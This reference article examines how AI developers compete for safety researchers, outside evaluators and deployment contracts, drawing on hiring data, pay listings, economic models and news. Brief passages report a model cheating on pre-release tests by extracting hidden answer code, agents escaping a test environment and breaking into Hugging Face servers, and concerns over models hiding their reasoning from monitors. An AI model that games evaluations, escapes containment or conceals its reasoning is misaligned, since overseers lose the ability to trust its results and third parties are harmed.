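# How competition among AI developers allocates safety researchers, outside evaluators and deployment contracts

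## What are AI developers competing for, and why does it matter for safety?

A small number of companies build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. They compete for customers, chips and investment. They also compete for three things that affect how dangerous their models turn out to be: safety researchers, outside evaluators the public will believe, and contracts for governments and companies to use the models. No central authority allocates these, so each developer gets what it can attract, invite or win, and there is no reason to expect equal shares.

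It is less obvious that unequal shares do any harm. A developer that hires most of the good safety researchers may build safer models while the rivals they left build less safe ones. Or the moves may change very little, because the researchers publish their work and other developers read it.

### A researcher, an evaluator team and a contract

In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that he had hired a head of preparedness, who is responsible for getting the company ready for the risks its models pose. OpenAI had advertised base pay of up to $555,000 a year for the job. The new head, Dylan Scandinaro, came from a safety team at Anthropic, according to Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*. Andrea Vallone moved from OpenAI to Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins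 Anthropic's alignment team*. At OpenAI she had led research on how models should respond to users who show emotional dependency or signs of mental illness.

Both belong to what this reference calls safety-relevant talent, meaning people whose skills reduce the risks of AI systems. They include researchers in alignment (getting models to pursue what people intend) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), as well as staff in evaluation, security, safeguards and safety policy. Developers compete for them with pay and with equity, which employees usually earn in stages and partly forfeit if they leave early. They also offer a mission and research conditions such as computing power, access to unreleased models and freedom to publish, and the researcher chooses among the offers. A move is not necessarily an expert's verdict on the old employer, because Vallone's and Scandinaro's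 verdicts would then contradict each other.

An external evaluator is an organization outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices. An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator whose staff work inside the company, with access to internal systems and people. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems that Anthropic's own risk assessors use, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

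An outside evaluator, paid or unpaid, has to be acceptable to the AI developer it will examine. OpenAI describes inviting outside experts to test its models in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on the leading companies, reports that developers typically grant access to non-public information through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Some developers also pay their evaluators. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for embedded evaluation, while METR was to use its own funds, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

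A deployment contract lets a government or company use a developer's models and sets out which uses are permitted. The best-known dispute over these terms began in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to accept any lawful use of Claude and Anthropic insisted on prohibiting mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Buyers award contracts through procurement, in which they state their requirements, compare offers and negotiate. Safety affects who wins only to the extent that the buyer asks for it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence.

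The three markets affect one another. Revenue from contracts pays researchers, who build safeguards that may help win more contracts. Mandeep Singh, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst whom Tang quotes, thought that Anthropic's attention to guardrails had helped it sell to businesses. Accenture works in two of the markets, because it evaluates Anthropic's models and also helps customers deploy AI. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic pointing out that Accenture's ordinary business includes this deployment work for companies and governments.

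### What one developer's gain costs another

Economists call a resource rival if one party's use of it leaves less for everyone else. The working time of researchers and evaluators is rival. Apollo Research, for example, studies whether models deceive or undermine the people overseeing them. In November 2026 it agreed to put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), which means those six people cannot spend that time at Google.

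A published method is non-rival, meaning that any number of developers can apply the same technique for detecting deception without using it up. A developer that shares a method loses at most a lead over its competitors. Computing power is rival, because a developer that lends out its chips can't use them until the loan ends. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists ways in which competing developers could cooperate, including sharing both kinds of good. He argues that exchanging alignment methods and evaluation metrics would avoid redundant work and raise the minimum level of safety across the industry, and that pooling computing power would let smaller developers run heavier tests.

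A little notation makes the difference plain. Let the safety of developer *i* be

*s*ᵢ = *f*(*h*ᵢ, *K*),

where *h*ᵢ is the number of hours its safety staff work and *K* is the stock of published methods. Take two developers, A and B, and hold their combined hours constant. A researcher who moves from A to B then takes away from *h*ᴀ exactly what she adds to *h*ʙ, while *K* stays as it was for both. Where safety depends mostly on *h*, developers are in a tug-of-war over people. Where it depends mostly on *K*, it hardly matters who employs the author of a good method, so long as her employer lets her publish.

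Knowledge can be shared without being used up, but employers can still keep it secret, and much practical knowledge is never published. Developers can get some of it by hiring. When a researcher changes jobs, her old employer loses her labour but keeps whatever she taught her colleagues, while her new employer gains her labour and as much of her know-how as her confidentiality agreement allows. Her move can therefore spread knowledge between developers without increasing the total supply of labour.

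The combined hours can also grow. In *Research acceleration*, an account of how coding agents have changed its work, OpenAI reports that the documented workweeks its researchers gave to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. Some of the increase came from new hires and some from OpenAI researchers who switched to safety work. Competitors lost no one when those researchers switched, and new hires need not come from competitors either. For example, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described his move from a grantmaker to a job helping to design Claude's character. The grantmaker lost him, but no other AI developer did.

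AI agents may further ease the shortage of safety researchers' time. By OpenAI's own measurements, its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. This figure covers research in general, but if safety research benefits as much, researchers' time will become less scarce and the computing power that runs the agents will matter more. Competition would then shift toward computing power, because developers can't use the same computing power at once, just as they can't share a researcher's hours.

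Contracts fit the scheme less well because they are business for developers to win, with conditions attached, and only indirectly an input to safety. A buyer can sign with several developers, so one developer's win need not shut out the others. Competition mainly puts pressure on the conditions. If a developer refuses to permit some use of its model and a competitor with a comparable model permits it, the first developer loses the work and the buyer goes ahead anyway.

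### Principals and agents

Principal-agent theory is the branch of economics that deals with delegation. A principal gives a task to an agent, who knows more than the principal about how well it was done. For example, when a manager asks a safety researcher to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, the manager is the principal and the researcher is the agent.

One problem that can arise even when nobody lies outright is hidden information, where the agent knows facts that the principal needs but lacks. A developer, for example, knows how it trained a model and what went wrong during training. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It presents embedded evaluators as a way to narrow the gap between what the company and outsiders understand. This is a fair description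 of the problem from a company that holds such information.

The other is hidden effort, where the principal sees the result but not the work behind it. If a safety test finds nothing, the model may be harmless or the tester may not have looked very hard, and the report would read the same either way. OpenAI's 77% has this problem because it measures time, and an outsider cannot tell what people achieved in that time. A percentage rise also doesn't show how much safety work there was in January.

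Models themselves can now distort test results by cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies to raise the score. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

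AI development involves several layers of delegation. The public relies on governments to control dangerous technology, and governments that have not built their own expertise rely on what developers tell them. A developer's board oversees its managers on behalf of shareholders and sometimes a wider mission. Felstead quotes OpenAI's charter, which commits it to AI that "benefits all of humanity", and also notes the incentive to win market share. Managers direct the researchers, who are usually the first to see that something is wrong. Their warnings have to pass back up through every layer, including people who may have reasons to soften them.

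Outside evaluators answer to two parties that want different things. A developer's managers give them access and have secrets to protect, while the public wants a full account of what they found. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the resulting post. METR disclosed this condition at the top of the post. The arrangement doesn't prove that OpenAI softened any finding, but readers can't check whether it did. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a summary or redacted version and give the full report to the board, executives and in some cases regulators, which would at least let people beyond the managers see the findings.

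### Rules, and the freedom to refuse

Mechanism design is the study of which rules produce a desired outcome even when people are self-interested and have private knowledge. In a public letter of September 2026, for example, more than 100 AI researchers called for evaluators who accept no payment that depends on their findings, The Straits Times reported. This rule would remove one reason to flatter the client, because the fee would be the same for favorable and unfavorable findings, but evaluators could still flatter the client in the hope of being hired again.

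If the parties are free to walk away, any such rule has to satisfy a participation constraint, meaning that each party must do at least as well by joining as by staying out. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets, according to NDTV. The eventual terms between Anthropic and METR give Anthropic no veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic may demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material. Both can accept the deal because the redactions help protect Anthropic's secrets and the right to dispute them helps protect METR's reputation.

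Suppose an independent evaluation is worth *b* to a developer in buyers' trust and regulators' goodwill, and the expected harm to the developer from leaks and embarrassment is *c*. The developer volunteers only if *b* ≥ *c*. If a law fines developers an amount *p* for refusing, the condition becomes *b* + *p* ≥ *c*, so a government can require deeper access than any developer would offer voluntarily.

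OpenAI's first round of embedded assessments looks consistent with this. In September 2026 Altman promised evaluators access like an employee's. In November the company named Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, but held that it fell short of Altman's pledge. The constraint would predict that a voluntary scheme shrinks between promise and contract,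 though ordinary caution in a pilot would look much the same from outside.

Sometimes *c* is high for reasons unrelated to secrets. Felstead describes the neglect of safety in a race as a collective-action problem, in which all developers would gain if they all cooperated, but each believes it does better by defecting. US antitrust law, which polices agreements between competitors, may make this worse, because the prospect of an investigation can deter developers from cooperating on safety even when the cooperation is lawful. He proposes legislation and official guidance to protect such cooperation, which would lower *c*.

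### Three questions that get run together

People arguing about how competition allocates safety researchers, outside evaluators and deployment contracts among AI developers tend to conflate three claims: that the allocation is uneven, that the unevenness makes particular developers safer or more dangerous, and that it changes the total risk.

How unevenly outside evaluators are spread across developers depends on the measure. OpenAI has named four embedded assessors and Anthropic has named three: METR, Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. But METR's access at Anthropic looks deeper than anything OpenAI has announced.

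The unevenness may or may not cause differences in safety between developers. Suppose the developer with the most safety researchers also has the fewest accidents. The researchers may have prevented accidents, or the company may already have been careful and attracted safety researchers for that reason. The second explanation is a selection effect, meaning that the difference between developers existed before the resource arrived, so the resource did not cause it.

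When a researcher moves between developers, the effect on total risk is the sum of the effects at both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senior researcher's move raises the yearly chance of a serious accident at her old employer from 1.0% to 1.3% and lowers it at her new one from 3.0% to 2.2%. The sum falls from 4.0 to 3.5 percentage points, so the move is good for everyone else even though it makes her old employer more dangerous. If the new employer already had plenty of people like her and its risk fell only to 2.9%, the sum would rise to 4.2. The head count and the direction of the effect at each company are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to tell whether total risk rose or fell.

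## Where have safety researchers gone?

It is hard to tell how many safety researchers there are or where they are moving. The two main hiring datasets cover researchers and engineers of every kind, so they don't distinguish people who make models more capable from people who check whether models deceive users. Most of the evidence specific to safety staff comes from people who publicly resigned, changed employers or lost their jobs.

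### Hires and departures at four developers

Zeki Data, a British data company, tracked 20,900 people at ten companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026. It included research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", a broad job title at AI developers. It excluded managers, executives, interns and everyone in customer-facing or non-technical roles. Nolan (2026) reported the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people in the included roles for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, hired about two for each departure in the third quarter of 2026, down from about twelve in the second quarter of 2023.

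DeepMind's latest figure comes from a later period than the other three, so the comparison is loose, and DeepMind was still adding people. Of those who had left in the past twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta, 14% to OpenAI and the other 40% to start-ups and elsewhere. Little can be inferred about safety from these shares, because the best-known recruits built their reputations on protein science and language models. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026, and two AlphaFold colleagues followed him. Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI.

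A high ratio of hires to departures partly reflects fast growth. Let *g* be a company's yearly growth and *d* the share of staff who leave in a year, taking both as fractions of the headcount at the start of the year. To grow by *g* the company has to hire *g* + *d*, so its ratio is

*r* = (*g* + *d*)/*d* = 1 + *g*/*d*.

Zeki put yearly growth in research and engineering headcount at 152% for Anthropic, 97% for OpenAI and 27% for DeepMind. If those rates held in 2025, the ratios imply that Anthropic lost about 7% of its starting headcount that year and OpenAI about 21%. If OpenAI had grown as fast as Anthropic but kept its own departure rate, its ratio would have been about 8 instead of 5.7. The rest of the gap comes from Anthropic's lower departure rate, which is itself partly due to growth, because recent hires have had little time to leave.

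Zeki also compared the expertise of people joining and leaving DeepMind. Specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners. Nolan describes this as a net loss, but it is a loss of share, not necessarily of number. If two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. The other fields Nolan mentions are computer vision, robotics and machine learning for science. She gives no figure for alignment, interpretability or any other safety specialism.

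### The earlier picture

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with its own employment database, found from LinkedIn profiles that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These hires joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. At the growth rates Zeki found, most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's current technical staff joined later, so the retention figures cover a small early workforce.

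SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. It attributed some of this to Anthropic's being a fashionable start-up and to DeepMind's larger, longer-serving team. SignalFire's retention figures support that explanation. DeepMind kept its hires almost as well as Anthropic did, so a general urge to leave DeepMind can't explain much of the 11-to-1 ratio.

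A ratio also doesn't show how many people moved. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, Anthropic hires most often from Google, Meta, Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks, in that order. OpenAI is not on the list, so hires from OpenAI may have been a small part of Anthropic's recruiting despite the 8-to-1 ratio.

SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge*, a separate study of engineering staff, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta hired two to three engineers for every one they lost. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* gives the exact ratios, which differ far less between companies than Zeki's do.

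| Developer | Nolan: hires per departure | OODA Loop: engineers hired per departure | SignalFire: staff still there after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 2.68 | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 2.18 | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 2.07 | 64% |
| Google | about 2 (DeepMind, third quarter of 2026) | 1.17 | 78% (DeepMind) |

Both sets of hiring ratios put the companies in the same order, and that order deserves more confidence than any single ratio. The two figures for Anthropic, 22 and 2.68, can't both describe the same workforce over the same period. Zeki counted a narrower group of staff, and the two firms that compiled the ratios may date arrivals and departures differently.

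### How a lopsided flow can arise without any preference for safety

In a hypothetical industry, a developer called Large has 3,000 engineers and another called Small has 600. Each year, one in ten engineers at each developer resigns and takes a vacancy at random. Large and Small each have 500 of the industry's 5,000 vacancies, so 30 of the 300 people who leave Large join Small, and 6 of the 60 who leave Small join Large. The flow is 5 to 1 in Small's favor, although nobody preferred Small.

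Now suppose that Small's engineers hold equity that they would forfeit by leaving, so that only one in twenty resigns. Three of them go to Large and the flow becomes 10 to 1. In general, if *N* is the number of engineers at a company, *q* the share who resign and *V* the number of vacancies, the ratio is

(*N*ʟ × *q*ʟ × *V*ₛ) / (*N*ₛ × *q*ₛ × *V*ʟ),

where the subscripts stand for Large and Small. Size, resignation rates and vacancies are enough to produce the kind of number that SignalFire reported.

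The explanation for the ratio depends partly on whether SignalFire compared raw counts or adjusted them for company size. "More likely" suggests an adjustment, while its remark about DeepMind's larger team suggests raw counts. With an adjustment, *N* drops out of the formula and the invented ratio falls from 10 to 2. Small would then need five times as many vacancies as Large to bring the ratio back to 10. A company that more than doubles its staff every year might have that many, but a real preference for Small would become a more natural explanation.

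Even a real preference may have nothing to do with safety, and the invented numbers are consistent with safety staff moving in either direction. The 30 engineers who joined Small could all work on making training faster, and the three who left could all be alignment researchers. The flow would still be 10 to 1 toward Small, even though every safety researcher who moved had left it.

Anthropic's commitment to safety seems to have attracted some top engineers (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*), but the ratio cannot show how many. According to the same article, DeepMind also reportedly holds some researchers to noncompete clauses, paying them not to join a rival for six to twelve months. A researcher who decides to leave may therefore show up in a competitor's numbers up to a year late.

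### Safety staff who left OpenAI

The best-known departures of safety staff began with OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to new products, and he joined Anthropic. Andrea Vallone later moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, where she reports to Leike, according to The Decoder. In her three years at OpenAI, she founded its Model Policy research team and contributed to GPT-4 and GPT-5.

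OpenAI closed another safety team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024, when its leader Miles Brundage left. The team had advised on how well prepared the company and the world were for AI that matches people at most work. Brundage became the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal for independent checks on developers, rather than joining a competitor.

In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and the company was merging its safety and research organizations under a new vice president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Two days before that article, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported that a senior safety and policy executive would leave OpenAI on July 24. The two articles probably describe the same departure, so a count based on headlines could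 easily include it twice. Chang also reported that several former OpenAI employees had already moved to Anthropic, but did not say how many of them worked on safety.

Dissolving or merging a safety team need not reduce the number of people who work on safety, because its members may continue that work on other teams. OpenAI reported a 77% rise in safety workweeks over a period that includes the merger. But a merger can also change which work employees record as safety work, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether employees did more safety work or relabelled existing work.

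The merger more clearly affects who hears safety staff's objections. Staff in a separate safety department report to someone whose main job is safety, while those in a merged department may report to someone who also has to get the next model finished. After a merger, they may also learn of problems sooner because they work beside the people training the model.

OpenAI has rebuilt safety teams as well as dissolved them, and its hiring of Dylan Scandinaro means that senior safety staff have moved in both directions between the two companies.

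### Resignations from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on February 9, 2026. In a letter to colleagues, he warned that "the world is in peril" and said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The same week, Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in a New York Times essay criticizing the company's advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate its users. Hitzig's objection is easier to assess than Sharma's because she named a policy, whereas his letter could refer to a particular decision at Anthropic or to the pressures of working at any AI company.

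On September 9, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in a widely read post that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, according to Sharma and Monalisa's opinion article, *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* He was not on the safety staff. He said neither company was acting responsibly, and some current Anthropic researchers publicly echoed parts of his concern.

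Anthropic lost the head of a safety team in February and a capabilities researcher in September, and both warned publicly about danger when they left. For anyone interested in safety, Zeki's rules would probably include the wrong people. They cover a researcher like Coxon but exclude managers and executives, which would leave out Heidecke and perhaps Sharma.

Lists of names have the opposite weakness, because they include only people who made news. A safety researcher who quietly changes jobs, or who has doubts and stays, rarely appears in them. In these accounts, three safety staff moved directly between OpenAI and Anthropic: Leike and Vallone left OpenAI for Anthropic, and Scandinaro left Anthropic for OpenAI. Three people are far too few to estimate a rate.

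### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on October 1, 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Balesni alleges that the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI denies this and says they violated its policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

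The dispute grew out of an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak was METR's technical contact inside OpenAI, Balesni also worked on the company's investigation, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

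The three had also raised concerns about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and staff can read those steps for signs of misbehaviour. A Wall Street Journal article, which also ran in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes a proposal by Balesni and others that developers agree not to build models that hide this reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI authorized him to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

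On September 1 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had used disappearing messages on Signal. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three deny sharing any with anyone outside OpenAI.

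METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak communicated with him on Signal and on OpenAI's internal Slack. Korbak could reasonably see those messages as part of his work with METR, but OpenAI could see them as contact with an outsider through a channel it had not approved.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In its statement to Forlini, OpenAI referred to a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

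The other two report different explanations. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organizations, which he took to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property. Wang says it cited her access to an executive's email. She had been given the access for recruiting work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, but it never did. In September, she says, she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what it objected to.

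OpenAI's research leaders replied at greater length on October 9, in a note that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. They wrote that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' public letter, but they did not describe the breach.

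Both sides could be partly right, because a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against its critics than against everyone else. To judge, an outsider would need to see the messages and the rule, and compare how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, so that comparison may never become public.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is one party's report of private conversations, and such fear is hard to observe from outside because it keeps people quiet. The three also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR. That has not happened, and in November OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors. They also feared that OpenAI would narrow what auditors could see, and the terms of access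 remain in dispute.

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. According to the Free Press Journal, he replied that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Safety researchers often need to discuss their work with people at other organizations, and a developer worried about its secrets may see this as leaking.

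### Headcounts, training programmes and other employers

SignalFire (2026) found that 9.2% of staff at six leading AI developers worked in human resources and recruiting, 5.1% in finance and 2.3% in legal, but it did not report a figure for safety. Job titles are a poor guide to who works on safety, because "member of technical staff" can describe someone who trains a model or someone who tests whether it is dangerous. None of these figures can be used to rank developers by the size of their safety staff.

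Following a group of safety researchers would be more informative than starting with all engineers and looking for the safety staff among them. Graduates of MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors, would make a suitable group. If most of one year's graduates joined Anthropic, that would be much better evidence of an advantage in hiring safety researchers than SignalFire's 8-to-1 ratio. The study would still need the number of safety vacancies at each developer, because graduates can only take jobs that exist.

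Tracking people through their published safety papers would capture more senior people, but it would miss many security and policy staff, who publish less. It would also depend on what employers let their staff publish. In 2025 DeepMind introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, according to Nolan's 2026 article. If such rules apply to safety work, a researcher could seem to have left the field while still doing the same job.

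Moves to evaluators, governments and universities are even harder to see in company data. Zeki's published figures list only Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI as destinations for people who left DeepMind, so the remaining 40% includes anyone who went to a university or a government institute.

Some safety researchers have moved from outside organizations to developers. Korbak, then at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni, then at Apollo Research, led a 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. Both later joined OpenAI. Such hires may give a developer a capable safety researcher while taking one from the organizations that check developers. METR has since hired Greenblatt from Redwood Research, but that move did not change the number of people working on outside scrutiny, because Redwood also assesses developers' safety measures.

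## Why do safety researchers choose one developer over another?

Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in May 2024 and took up almost the same job he had just quit. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, read this as a sign that a developer's commitment to safety was starting to affect where people work. The same article contains another explanation. OpenAI had never given Leike's team the resources it promised, so he might have moved simply to get the work done, even if he thought the two companies were equally sincere.

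Most moves have several possible explanations. A researcher may care about pay, mission, research conditions and working with particular colleagues, and her contract may restrict where she can go. People who move rarely rank their reasons in public. The evidence is best on base pay, which employers publish, and much thinner on the rest.

### Pay and equity

Developers' job advertisements give salary ranges for safety work. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* job includes training models to defeat the company's own safety techniques. OpenAI's *Researcher, Loss of Control* (2026) is in its Safety Systems department, and the company has also advertised a general alignment job. Google DeepMind's two posts are *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* and the more senior *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*. For comparison,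 the table includes one job outside safety, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling*, which involves keeping the company's main training runs going.

| Developer and job | Base salary | Other pay advertised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment | $350,000–$500,000 | equity, optional matching of donated equity |
| Anthropic, pretraining | $350,000–$850,000 | optional matching of donated equity |
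| OpenAI, alignment | $295,000–$500,000 | equity |
| OpenAI, loss of control | $295,000–$445,000 | equity, bonus for eligible staff |
| Google DeepMind, safety engineer | $174,000–$253,000 | equity, 15% bonus target |
| Google DeepMind, senior staff scientist | $262,000–$365,000 | equity, 25% bonus target |

Anthropic and OpenAI have the same maximum base salary for alignment work, so base pay does little to explain why senior people move between them. An engineer at the top of DeepMind's range who also earned the full 15% bonus would make about $291,000, slightly less than the bottom of OpenAI's range, so pay alone could tempt her to move to OpenAI. The comparison is rough, because the jobs may differ in seniority and Google's equity may be worth more or less than its rivals'.

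At Anthropic, the alignment and pretraining jobs start at the same salary, but the top of the pretraining range is $350,000 higher. The alignment range was unchanged at the end of June, when the company advertised the job again in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026). Alignment researchers may accept lower pay because they care about the work. People who can run very large training runs may also be scarcer, and the pretraining job requires five days a week in the office and some nights and weekends during launches.

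Salary may be the smaller part of the offer. Lazzaro reported packages as high as $10 million for experienced AI researchers and engineers in 2024, and most of a package that size has to be something other than salary. The advertisements promise equity but don't state the amount. Chang reported that OpenAI was preparing to go public in July 2026, which gives staff a reason to stay until they can sell their shares. Many departures after the listing would therefore be weak evidence that staff had just lost confidence in the company's safety work.

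Anthropic's donation matching is an unusual kind of pay because only employees who donate benefit from it. If the company matched gifts one for one (a hypothetical rate), a researcher who gave away $100,000 in shares would direct $200,000 to charity. This would appeal most to recruits who want to give money away, who presumably include some people worried about AI risk.

A high salary can also compensate for an unpleasant job. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's head of preparedness would get equity on top of the $555,000 salary, and quoted Altman warning applicants that the job would be stressful. It's hard to tell how much of the offer was for the stress and how much was needed to hire someone away from a competitor.

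### Access, publication and legal limits

Some safety research is very hard to do outside a developer. Anthropic's alignment staff assess models before release. OpenAI's alignment scientists put promising techniques into the models the company deploys, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science*. DeepMind's engineers apply their techniques to frontier models, the most capable ones. Access to models is therefore a good reason to leave a university for a developer, but a weak reason to choose one of these three over another.

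Safety researchers have a stronger reason to choose a competitor if a developer withholds computing power from its safety staff. An applicant can't check a promise of computing power before she joins, and the history of Jan Leike's team at OpenAI suggests that she should discount it.

Anthropic and OpenAI use publication to attract alignment researchers. Anthropic makes writing research papers part of the job, and OpenAI promises work on "externally publishable results". DeepMind's embargo on some papers would be a reason to leave if it covers safety research. Letting people publish also has a disadvantage for the employer, because a good paper helps competitors work out whom to hire.

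Non-compete clauses can't explain much of the movement between OpenAI and Anthropic, since both are based in San Francisco and California law voids nearly all such clauses. They matter more at DeepMind, which is based in London and reportedly holds some researchers to them. A researcher whom DeepMind pays during the non-compete period may lose little money, but she spends that time away from the newest models.

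Lazzaro also mentions that OpenAI made employees sign non-disparagement agreements, which restricted criticism of the company. Such agreements can keep employees from explaining why they moved, even though they remain free to move. Public explanations for departures from OpenAI in that period may therefore leave out some of the harshest reasons.

### Workers who share the mission

In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005) developed an economic theory of organizations such as public bureaucracies and nonprofits, where the mission matters more than profit. They call staff who believe in the mission "motivated agents". These workers get something from the job besides money, so their employer can pay them less, and competition tends to match workers to the missions they prefer.

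A stripped-down version has two developers, A and B, which pay *w*ᴀ and *w*ʙ a year. Let θ, between 0 and 1, measure how much a researcher cares about A's mission, and let *m* be the yearly pay that a fully committed researcher would give up to serve it. B's mission is worth nothing to her. Working at A is then worth *w*ᴀ + *m*θ and working at B is worth *w*ʙ, so she joins A when

*w*ᴀ + *m*θ > *w*ʙ, which is the same as θ > (*w*ʙ − *w*ᴀ)/*m*.

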